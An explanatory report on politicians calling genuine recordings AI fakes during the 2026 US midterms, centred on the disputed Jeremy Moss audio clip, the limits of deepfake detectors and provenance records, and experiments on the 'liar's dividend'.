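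Goodwin wrote that the episode had "upended" the race. It changed what the candidates had to talk about for at least a week, but El-Sayed won in November (Guillen, 2026, *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator*). Nobody knows how many votes El-Sayed lost because of the row. The row depended very little on whether the clip was genuine, because people were angry about what Piker had said on a live broadcast, and he didn't dispute having said it. If someone had proved the clip fake on 19 August, Piker could still have made the same argument with a different example.

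Moss also won, leading his Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, by 59.5% to 38% with about 77.5% of the vote counted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish Democrat Jeremy Moss wins Michigan House seat in US midterm election*. The district has become a Democratic stronghold, so his victory isn't evidence that voters believed his denial. It also isn't evidence that the clip was fake, and the recording was still disputed on election day.

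### What exactly did Moss deny?

After Piker's broadcast, Moss told the Detroit News that the clip was "manipulated, either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". Baker suggested that Moss's denials might have referred to the false captions. The statement on X can be read that way, but the later one to the Detroit News doesn't fit well, because captions have nothing to do with stitching audio together.

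Moss's uncertainty about the method isn't suspicious in itself, because a person can be sure he never said something without knowing how someone made it sound as if he did. But the two explanations call for different tests, and a clip could pass one and fail the other.

A simpler denial concerned a recording in which Vice President JD Vance seemed to mock Elon Musk. Vance's communications director called the whole recording "100% fake", and software from the detection company Reality Defender rated it "likely fake", according to 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*.

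Goodwin asked Moss's spokeswoman whether he denied making specific statements in the clip, including the one about the purpose of his campaign, but she did not answer. If Moss had, for example, accepted the first sentence and denied the second, analysts would have known where to look for a cut.

His denial is still much firmer than Randy Fine's remarks about the doorbell video. Whoever made the recording could release a longer version and embarrass him, so denying it was risky if the clip was genuine. That risk is slight evidence in his favour, and his campaign's silence about individual sentences is slight evidence against him, but neither settles whether the clip is genuine.

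### What the tests of the clip found

It is harder to prove a recording genuine than to expose a fake. One impossible detail is enough to expose a fake, but passing many tests doesn't prove a recording genuine, because a good enough fake would pass them too.

The Washington Post asked specialists to examine the clip for Goodwin's article. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, is also chief science officer of GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes. He ran the clip through the company's model and found no evidence that AI had generated the voice. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in AI-generated content, said Hive, a commercial detector, had not flagged it either. He added that ElevenLabs, a leading maker of voice software, had said its tool did not produce the clip.

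Developers typically build these detectors by collecting many recordings they know to be real or synthetic and training software to tell the two apart. The software may pick up unnatural timing, or patterns in the sound that people can't hear. It then gives each new recording a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a recording counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

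The software is trained on the fakes its developers had, so it may miss those from a newer program. Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a radio interview from July, reported Farid's view that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created. GetReal may well have improved its model since building it, but a clean result in September could still mean either that the voice was human or that the model failed to detect a fake from an unfamiliar generator.

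The answer from ElevenLabs rules out only one company's product. Other companies sell voice cloning, and a forger can also run free software on a home computer, in which case no company has a record of the output.

Moss also suggested that somebody had stitched the clip together. Joining two pieces of audio can leave traces, such as a sudden change in the background hum, an echo that doesn't match or a breath that is cut off. Analysts can listen for these and look for them in a picture of the sound's frequencies. Farid said that the clip didn't sound spliced. He is better placed to judge than most people, but an editor who cuts during a pause and joins two sentences from the same speech leaves far fewer traces. Each time someone compresses and reposts the file, more of the traces may disappear.

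Cutting off the beginning and end of a recording leaves no join. Suppose the speaker had been imitating a critic and had said "my opponents will tell you that" just before the clip starts. The 25 seconds would be genuine but badly misleading. Nick Sortor's clip of the phone call about Talarico left out the two failed searches in this way, and people discovered the omission only because the full call came out. No analysis of the Moss clip alone can recover what came before it.

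The clip's metadata, information a device or program writes into a file, suggests that somebody recorded it on an iPhone. This would fit a person quietly recording in an audience or a meeting. However, free programs can rewrite metadata. A forger could also get accurate metadata without them, by playing a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker and recording it on a real iPhone.

Re-recording synthetic speech can also fool a detector, because the room and the microphone add natural noise and hide some signs of synthesis. Nicolas Müller and colleagues tested this in 2025 by playing synthetic speech through various loudspeakers and recording it again. They measured each detector at the setting where it misjudged real and fake speech equally often. For the best of the six open-source detectors, the error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%.

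Nothing suggests that anyone did this to produce the Moss clip. The tests make it less likely that AI generated the voice, but they provide little evidence about whether someone carefully edited the recording and none about whether context is missing.

### How much does a detector's answer prove?

A detector's result means little without some idea of what share of recordings are fake. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 900 are real and 100 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips.

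| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Fake clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All clips | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 clips, and 45 of them are real. A newsroom that treated every flag as proof of a fake would misjudge a third of the flagged clips, even though the detector classifies 94.5% of all the clips correctly.

A politician can exploit those 45 errors, and he can also try several detectors. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real clips, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine recording. His campaign can then publish that result and omit the other four. Reporters should therefore ask which other detectors the campaign tried.

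A detector did not flag the Moss clip. In the example, 855 of the 865 unflagged clips are real, or almost 99%. But the example's mix of 900 real clips and 100 fakes may overstate the share of real clips among damaging audio posted anonymously during a campaign. If half of such clips were fake, the same detector would pass 475 real ones and 50 fakes out of 1,000, so about 90% of those it passed would be real. If it also caught only 60% of fakes, because many came from new software, it would pass 200 fakes and the figure would fall to 70%.

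A second detector also found nothing, which helps, but perhaps not by much. If both companies trained their software on similar fakes, both may miss the same new ones.

### How well do detectors and people do?

The detector in the example may be better than many real ones. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues published tests of detectors on deepfakes that people had come across online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 48% lower on audio and 50% lower on video than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since, so these figures may not describe 2026.

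Ordinary listeners are bad at telling real voices from AI clones. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid played people voice recordings of less than 20 seconds. When listeners heard a real person's voice and an AI clone of it, they took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a synthetic voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The Moss clip is hardly longer than those recordings, so a listener's claim that it "sounds just like him" is very little evidence that it is genuine.

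In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of voice clones and 62% of real human voices to be human. The four-point gap shows that they could barely tell the two apart. They doubted nearly two in five real voices even though no politician had called the recordings fake. However, they knew the test was about AI, so they probably listened more suspiciously than voters scrolling past a clip.

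A voter might ask a chatbot instead, but most chatbots failed the Brennan Center's tests. Researchers used AI tools to make fake election material, including an image of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a memo on what looked like federal letterhead, then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Ahmed reported that the center tested the chatbots again after a new California law on AI-generated media took effect in August, and they still couldn't spot AI-generated images.

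The published account of the Brennan Center's test doesn't give the rate at which chatbots call genuine images fake. That rate matters more to people like Moss's critics, who want to know whether to believe his denial. A chatbot that called everything authentic would never wrongly dismiss a real recording, but it would fail the test completely and its answers would be worthless.

The California law takes a more promising approach by requiring AI companies to mark their own output. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), generative AI providers with many users must put machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer the public a free tool that can find the marks. Checking for a mark doesn't require guessing whether something looks or sounds artificial. If the tool finds a company's mark, the file very probably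 came from that company's system, or at least passed through it.

Companies were slow to provide the tools. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, examined thirteen companies that the law appeared to cover. Working with the human rights group WITNESS, it found that several platforms did not yet have detection tools, Compliance Week reported. Even a perfect tool of this kind couldn't prove the Moss clip genuine. It could show only that the clip lacked one company's mark, which is about as much as ElevenLabs told van Ess.

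### Evidence from outside the clip

Investigators may learn more from other evidence than from running the same 25 seconds through another detector. They could start by comparing the voice with recordings of Moss, which should be plentiful because he is a state senator. Software can measure features of the voice in each recording and estimate how much more likely the similarities are if the speaker is the same person than if the speakers are different. Neither of the Post's specialists made such a comparison.

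A voice mismatch would have helped Moss a great deal, although poor sound can also cause one. A match would have been less decisive, because voice clones are designed to match. It would have ruled out most strangers and bad impersonators, but analysts would still have needed other methods to rule out AI and editing.

The original file would be better still, because its owner could let an examiner inspect the phone, check whether the recording is stored where the phone's recorder would have saved it, and compare it with other recordings made on the same device. Above all, the file might be longer than 25 seconds. Farooqi told the Post that she couldn't share anything about the clip's origins or who recorded it, so an examiner has no lead for finding the original.

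Tracing where a file came from can work when forensic analysis alone would leave doubts. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Farid, who discussed the case with Scientific American, was among those whose analysis of the audio helped to show that it was fake. Police also traced the email account that had sent the recording, which led them to a suspect with a motive, the school's athletic director, whom they arrested.

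Witnesses can help even without the file. If Moss said those words at a meeting, other people heard them, and one of them could say where the meeting was and what came next. It would help Moss if he named the event and six attendees said he never said anything like that. They might be loyal to him or have poor memories, but reporters can question them separately. Nobody has publicly identified the event, so nobody knows whom to ask.

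Other footage of the same moment is often the best check, because an altered video will look different from the others. But someone has to verify the comparison footage too, as a newsroom in Oregon found out in October 2026. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) covers a viral video of Nafisa Fai, a county commissioner and candidate, speaking at an event in Minnesota. The version that spread on X showed an upside-down American flag behind her. The Oregon Journalism Project reported that the video was a deepfake, then retracted the story. It had published a manipulated image that someone had supplied.

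The manipulated image resembles the forged counter-evidence that Chesney and Citron thought would be risky for a liar to use, because journalists might expose it. Here, a newsroom published the image, and the manipulation was exposed only after readers had seen a headline calling the video a deepfake. The retraction doesn't by itself prove the video authentic, but it removed the evidence for calling it fake.

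### How a provenance record works

All these methods begin after a dispute has started, whereas provenance records attach evidence to a file when it is created. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials.

For a recording from a phone or camera, the process works roughly like this:

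1. The device holds a secret key, usually in a protected part of its hardware. An approved authority issues a certificate that links the key to the maker or the device.
2. When somebody takes a picture or makes a recording, the device calculates a hash, which is a short code computed from the contents of the file. If anyone changes even one word of the audio, the code will no longer match.
3. The device writes a record containing the hash and details such as the type of device and the time. It signs the record with the secret key. Other people can check the signature but can't produce it without the key.
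4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds another signed record, which lists the changes and refers back to the earlier record.
5. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signatures and certificates. A mismatch means that someone has changed the file since the last signature.

If the phone that recorded the Moss clip had done all this, and the person who shortened the recording had used a program that kept the records, anyone could have seen that a phone had made the recording at a particular time and that someone had cut it to 25 seconds. Moss would have found it much harder to call the clip a complete fabrication, but he could reasonably have demanded the rest of the recording.

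The records would not have identified the speaker or shown whether the phone was in front of a person or a loudspeaker. A signature can show where a file came from and whether somebody has altered it, but not that what people say in it is true, or even that the scene wasn't staged.

### Who uses these records?

Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and other camera makers added them to some professional models. Phones matter more for politics because most people who record a candidate off guard will use one. In early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 began attaching the credentials to images edited with AI on the phone. Later that year, Google's Pixel 10 began attaching them to every photograph taken with its own camera app. The iPhone did not attach them to ordinary audio recordings in November 2025, when the Moss clip appeared on Reddit, so their absence from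 that clip doesn't show whether it is genuine.

Records are useful to voters only if platforms keep and display them. Many platforms compress uploaded files or convert them to another format, which often removes the record. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and its notice was easy to miss. A platform that removes the record from a fake video will usually remove it from a genuine one too.

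California wants to change this by law. A legislative analysis from the California State Assembly describes a plan to label all AI-generated content as fake, label much real content as real, and display these labels prominently online. Only the rules for AI companies applied before the midterms, so the part of the plan that could help people prove a recording genuine was not yet in force during the campaign. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that a second law, signed in October 2025, postponed the rules for AI companies to 2 August 2026. It also created duties for large platforms, starting in 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices, starting with new devices in 2028.

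The system can also fail technically. In 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken with the signing feature on. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. This was the right response, but it left honest users of the feature with records that viewers could no longer rely on.

### The trouble with a missing record

Secret recordings pose the hardest problem. A campaign worker who records a candidate taking a bribe may fear that details in the file will reveal whose phone made it and where. The standard lets people leave out some of these details, but a frightened source may not know how or may not trust that it works. Sending a copy through an app that removes all the metadata is safer for the source, but it also removes the evidence that would have made the recording hard to deny.

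Voters may then treat a missing record as a sign of fakery, and they would have more reason to as records became more common. The earlier example had 900 real clips and 100 fakes. If no fake has a valid record and 10% of the real clips do, then 810 real clips and 100 fakes lack one, and a clip without a record is still 89% likely to be real. If 95% of the real clips have a record, only 45 lack one, and that likelihood falls to 31%.

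A missing record would be a sensible reason to doubt an average clip, but not a leaked one. If people who leak recordings always remove the records, genuine leaks will lack them as often as fakes do, so viewers can't use the absence to tell whether a leaked clip is real. A politician caught in a leaked clip could still point out that nearly every honest video has a record and ask why this one doesn't, and his question will sound more persuasive the better the system works for ordinary footage.

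A source can show a reporter the original file with its signed record intact, and the newspaper can check the signature and publish a copy without the details that would expose the source. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper. When Talarico's campaign let a reporter look at the pictures from his backyard, some of his opponents refused to accept the reporter's word.

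## Does calling a real recording fake win support?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported the first experiments on whether falsely calling something fake helps a politician. After a pilot in August 2020, the researchers ran five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in all. The last two took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are only a starting point for thinking about 2026.

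Every participant learned of something offensive or embarrassing that a real politician had said, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* lists the four politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, who died in 2010, and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. The researchers picked people who were no longer in office or running for it so that the experiments wouldn't influence an election.

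Three of the experiments used only text. In the other two, about half the participants watched a clip of roughly ten seconds and the rest read a transcript. The researchers randomly varied the politician's reply. They wrote the replies themselves and told participants so afterwards. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

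### Two ways to call something fake

One reply relied on what the researchers call informational uncertainty. The politician says the story is false and that it is hard to know what is true these days, without having to explain what really happened. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered questions about photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos from 2012 and that people should be patient. The researchers expected this reply to work best on people in the political middle, who have no strong loyalty to fall back on when unsure of the facts.

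The other reply used oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames his enemies for the story. Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, did this in 2017 after recordings came out of him insulting women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed the recordings were real. The researchers expected this reply to work best on members of the politician's own party, who would welcome a reason to stay loyal.

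### Much weaker against video

The table shows how much each reply raised the politician's rating, compared with no reply, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would lift an average rating to about the 58th percentile of the ratings people gave when the politician did not reply.

| Reply | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
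|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments that compared a denial with silence, the average gain after a text report was 0.17 for uncertainty and 0.21 for blaming opponents. These effects are respectable for a single short statement, but the largest gain on any one question was only 0.29 points on the five-point scale.

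It isn't clear why blaming opponents worked against video in November 2022 but not in February 2021. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, and Chesney and Citron predicted that the liar's dividend would grow with awareness. But the experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the result. The later one took place just after the 2022 midterms, when people may have felt more partisan, and it recruited participants through a different company. In that sample, 96% passed both attention checks, against 44% in February 2021, and only 12% were Republicans.

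The comparison between text and video was also slightly uneven. The politician denied the story after a text report but claimed that the clip was a deepfake after a video, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. Some participants may have found that harder to believe regardless of how convincing the video was.

The researchers had originally planned to analyse the two denials together. When they did this for November 2022, leaving out the question about donations, the gain was 0.23 for text and 0.11 for video, both statistically significant. False claims of fakery therefore did sometimes work against video, but less well than against text.

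### Who came back to the politician?

In the text condition in February 2021, about 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who gave no reply. After either denial, this fell to between 32% and 34%. Less opposition doesn't necessarily mean more support, as the supplement's charts show. The next table gives the share of participants in the November 2022 text-only experiment who agreed that they would support the politician.

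| Participants | No reply | Uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Independents | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| Opposing party | 23% | 17% | 23% |

Each percentage comes from roughly 235 to 460 people, so a difference of five or six points could easily be due to chance. The gains in the politician's own party are large enough that they probably are not. Among independents, the share who would not support him fell from 53% to 35% after the uncertainty reply and to 32% after he blamed opponents, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in neutral answers. In the opposing party, blaming opponents cut the share who would not support him from 60% to 48% but did not add any supporters.

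Schiff and colleagues emphasise that the denials worked across party lines, and their combined score supports this. Across all the text experiments, blaming opponents raised the score by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the opposing one. Democrats and Republicans responded in much the same way. But someone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" raises the average and still votes for the other candidate. The denials would probably help a candidate most by keeping disappointed supporters from staying at home.

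Some people may have returned to supporting the politician without believing his denial. In the text-only experiment of November 2022, 44% of those who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% after the uncertainty reply and 35% after he blamed opponents. But the earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief, even where support rose. Perhaps some participants liked a politician who fought back, or who shared their low opinion of the press. If so, he might keep their support even if the recording were proved genuine.

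### Did the excuse add anything to the lie?

A test of whether the excuse itself helps should compare a claim of fakery with an ordinary denial. Schiff and colleagues made this comparison in October 2021 with 2,996 people, all of whom read a text report in which the politician apologised, simply denied the remark, or denied it with the uncertainty reply. They based the apology on Murtha's real one.

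The uncertainty reply earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not do clearly better than the apology, but the gap between it and the uncertainty reply was 0.06, which is small enough to be chance.

The liar's dividend depends on people knowing that convincing fakes exist. If a plain "I never said that" works about as well as claiming the evidence is fake, most of the benefit may come from denying the accusation and little from AI. The experiment can't settle this, because people who read a plain denial in 2021 might have thought of fake news without any prompting.

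The experiments also didn't show anyone a video followed by a plain denial that made no mention of fakery. That omission matters because "I never said that" is a plausible answer to a written report, but it sounds absurd in response to a video unless the politician can explain the video. Deepfakes give politicians an explanation they didn't have before.

### A larger gain with video

One later experiment did find a clear gain from calling a real video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people in Germany in early 2024. Each watched genuine footage of an American state legislator who slurred and paused while speaking, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democrat in Connecticut. The researchers asked them to imagine coming across the clip on social media with a claim that the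 politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

Phelan averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey averaged 4.07 after the claim and 3.01 after the apology. The claim's advantage over the apology was roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the advantage Schiff and colleagues found with text.

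The apology probably explains much of this difference. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed it, so viewers are unlikely to rate him a strong leader. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing, and they suggest adding one. Their experiment therefore shows that lying worked better than apologising, but doesn't test whether it worked better than silence. The earlier video experiments compared a denial with silence, not with an apology, so the results don't contradict each other.

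The deepfake claim did make people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology. Even viewers who read that he had apologised for what it showed were therefore undecided, on average. The researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspicious. Slurred speech is also easy to fake without AI. In 2019 somebody slowed down a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House, to make her seem drunk.

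Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings, which again suggests that apologizing does damage. The sample was small and young, and nearly two thirds were students. Participants had no party loyalty to either politician and could not vote for them, which removes one complication but makes the result hard to apply to Texas or Connecticut.

Other work supports the narrower claim that an accusation can make people doubt a real video. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants an authentic political speech labelled as misinformation or disinformation. Among the 788 people who completed the second round, the accusation made the speech seem less credible, even when it came after a delay, and the effect lasted three days. The accusation did not change participants' views on the policy in the speech, and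 they found harsher accusations less credible than milder ones.

Partisans may doubt a damaging recording of their own politician even if nobody calls it fake. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) asked people to sort real videos from deepfakes, and many mistook authentic clips for deepfakes when the clips showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The data came from 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Supporters who already suspect a clip need less persuading when the politician calls it fake, but the denial may also get credit for doubts they would have had anyway.

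### What happens when somebody corrects the denial?

In the April 2021 experiment, some of the 2,518 participants read the uncertainty reply and then a nonpartisan fact-checking organisation's statement that the politician disputed the story but had made the comments as originally reported. The reply alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence. When the fact-check followed, support was 0.01 standard deviations below the level for silence, which is no real difference.

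Schiff and colleagues take this as evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the gain. This is encouraging, but the gain in that experiment was small and only borderline significant, so there was little to eliminate. The fact-check also came immediately and went unanswered. In a campaign, the politician can respond to the fact-checkers, and many voters will never see the fact-check. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the extra material about spotting fakes that the researchers offered at the end.

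More worryingly, the politician was about as popular after the fact-check as if he had said nothing. Given the margin of error, a penalty much larger than 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. If this holds in real campaigns, a politician who falsely calls a recording fake can gain support if nobody checks, and has little to lose if somebody does.

That may overstate how well lying works. The fact-check never called the politician a liar, and participants didn't see a second scandal in which his credibility might have mattered. A forensic report, a longer version of the recording or a former aide who confirms it could do much more damage than a one-sentence fact-check. No known experiment has tested for such a penalty or compared a fact-checker's rebuttal of a false denial with a forensic expert's.

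More research has examined correcting actual fakes. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice to 2,085 people. The fake videos damaged reputations, the text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Other studies found the damage harder to undo. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American version used a fake in which Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who broke into the Capitol. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the fake but did not repair the politician's reputation.

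*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler), an experiment with 802 people, found that a deepfake harmed a politician's image even though viewers didn't find it very credible. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) similarly found that most participants relied on what they saw in a video to judge guilt after a warning that it was fake, including people who said they believed the warning.

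These studies used fake videos, but a genuine clip that viewers wrongly dismiss as fake may do similar lasting damage, which would help explain why denials do poorly against video. Schiff and colleagues suspect that honest politicians may not get a "truth-teller's dividend" from denying a fake video either.

### From a survey to a campaign

The survey results probably overstate the benefit of a single denial. Participants saw the scandal and the denial together, but in a real campaign the two may be days apart, and many people see only one of them. A denial can't persuade people who miss it, and people who see only the denial may learn of the scandal from it, which would hurt the politician. Participants also gave their ratings immediately, whereas in a real campaign an opponent could replay the clip for weeks.

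Repeating the claim could make it more or less effective. A politician who says every day that a video is fake might weaken people's confidence in it, or he might keep reminding them that it exists. Allies can also repeat the claim for him, but no experiment here included that. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that a politician who makes the claim too often might eventually be hurt by it.

How well people know the scandal also matters. Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar. People tend to believe what they have seen before, so familiarity may have protected those videos from the denial. A new clip of a little-known candidate for Congress would lack that protection. But voters usually have firmer opinions of sitting politicians than of retired ones, and those opinions are harder to change.

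The contrast between text and video is also less clear outside a survey. In the November 2022 experiment, 99% of those assigned a video clicked to watch it. On a phone, many people read a headline or a friend's summary and never watch the video. They learn of the scandal through text, so the politician's denial may work as well on them as it did in the text experiments. A genuine video should therefore protect the public best when it is short and people watch it.

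Participants in these experiments said whether they would vote for a politician, but none of the experiments observed a vote. Their answers had no consequences, and participants in the American experiments couldn't have voted for the politician anyway. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people's social, economic and personal circumstances influence their votes more than AI-generated content does. Those circumstances very likely also influence votes more than claims about AI-generated content do.

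A small effect can still matter in a close race. Suppose 200,000 people vote, a fifth of them have heard about a damaging recording, and half of those also hear the candidate call it fake. If the denial wins back 2% of the people who hear it, the candidate gains 400 votes. That would decide very few congressional elections, but it could decide a primary or a state legislative seat. The 2% is invented because none of these studies measured the real figure.

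### What the results predict for the 2026 cases

Randy Fine's remark that the doorbell video might be AI was closest to the uncertainty reply. Judging by the experiments, it would have won him little or no more support than silence among people who watched the clip, because this kind of reply failed against video both times researchers compared it with silence. His office's earlier answer probably made it even less effective. It might have worked better with people who had only read about the mailbox. An apology could have lost him more support than the denial if voters reacted as the German participants did, though looking through somebody's envelopes is much easier to excuse than being drunk at work.

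Fine and Donald Trump both hedged, but the experiments didn't test hedging on its own. Hameleers and Marquart found that milder accusations were more credible, which suggests that "it might be AI" could work better than "it is AI". But their milder accusation was still definite. A politician who only raises a possibility may sound reasonable to some people and evasive to others.

No known experiment has tested denials of audio alone, so the effect of denying the audio clip attributed to Jeremy Moss is harder to predict. Schiff and colleagues list this as an open question. They cite evidence that fake audio is about as believable as fake video, which might mean that genuine audio is as hard to discredit as genuine video. But listeners are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones, and an audio clip has no face or room to check. A denial should therefore work at least as well against audio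 as against video, though this is a guess.

Many people read the Moss clip as a quotation in a post, so the results for text may apply to them. Based on those results, his denial would have helped him somewhat, mainly among Democrats. We would expect the same effect whether or not he was telling the truth, since voters had no way to know. If he was telling the truth, the help was deserved and was not a liar's dividend.

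Moss also complained that nobody had said where the audio came from, and that may have been the more persuasive part of his statement. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of social media in Sudan, looked at reactions to a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024. It supposedly captured General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, talking with a senior officer, but investigators found that it was AI-generated. In the study's breakdown of the reactions, 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% support for the general, while only 10.3% mentioned AI. People who rejected the recording were right, but most of their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine one too. Sudan was at war, and its social media users may not resemble voters in suburban Detroit. Still, a politician who wants people to ignore a recording may do better by attacking whoever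 posted it than by calling it fake.

The experiments apply least well to Trump's remark about the pictures from Minab. Participants judged politicians for the politicians' own statements, but the pictures concerned a missile strike and Trump wasn't in them. Almost every American also had a settled opinion of him. The Fox News interviewer described the photographs to him, so people who heard about them only from that interview were closer to the text condition, where casting doubt works better. That would suggest a small gain in support among Republicans who were uneasy about the strike and very little change among anyone else.

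## Did voters come to doubt authentic material?

A politician can benefit from falsely denying that a recording is real even if voters' general trust in recordings has not fallen. To measure whether that trust fell in 2026, researchers would have needed to start before the campaign did. In January, for example, they could have shown several thousand voters a mix of genuine and fake political clips and asked which were real. In October, they would have tested the same people on different clips, because many would have learned the truth about the first ones. Half the voters would have seen set A first and the other half set B, in case one set was harder.

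The researchers would also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because every American lived through the same campaign. They could compare states, since the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted ran in only 34 of them. Suppose belief in genuine clips fell from 75% to 68% in Texas, and from 75% to 72% in a state without AI ads. Something nationwide would probably explain three of the seven points in Texas, and the deepfakes there might explain the other four. Four points could be an underestimate, because people elsewhere saw the Texas videos online.

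A difference of four points would also be hard to detect. If researchers surveyed 1,000 different people in each state on each date, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. Interviewing the same people twice gives a more precise estimate, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. The center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by about 12 points in those four months. The margin of error on that change was about 3.6 points for the people interviewed twice, compared with 4.9 points for the two full samples.

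A panel that might have detected a modest fall in trust existed during the campaign, but the center's AI questions did not cover recordings. In response to the closest question, which the center asked only in the summer, 51% expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, and 12% expected it to help.

Three researchers in Australia, Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, planned a study that would come closer to answering this question. It would follow a panel of people over an election campaign and include an experiment in which some of them read about hypothetical threats from AI. But it would measure attitudes to elections, democracy and AI regulation rather than belief in a particular clip.

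### Worry, confidence and being fooled

American voters were worried about AI. In a Marist University poll from 2–4 March 2026, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. They had also worried before the 2024 election. In a survey published in May 2024 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 78% expected at least one kind of AI abuse to affect the result. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that worry grew. Tuquero reported after the 2024 vote that the expected surge of AI misinformation never came, so worry is a poor guide even to how many fakes people will encounter.

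Disapproval of deepfakes is also weak evidence of doubt about authentic material, since people can find fake videos disgraceful and still believe genuine ones. In *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, Greenwood (2026) reported on the political consultants' survey of 1,568 likely voters. In that survey, 93% said that AI videos of an opponent saying things they never said were unacceptable even with a notice disclosing the AI, and slightly more objected to them without one.

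More than half of Americans said they were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content, according to a September 2025 Pew Research Center study mentioned in Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026). Their low confidence was probably justified, since people do little better than chance in many tests. But the finding doesn't show whether they came to doubt authentic material, because a person who can't tell real from fake might doubt everything, believe everything or trust only certain sources.

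*Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) reports that 43% of voters polled said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. An earlier version of the story gave 40%. These self-reports are more useful than a measure of worry because they describe something that people did, but they concern mistaking fakes for real material rather than doubting authentic material. They also leave out everyone who was fooled and never realized it.

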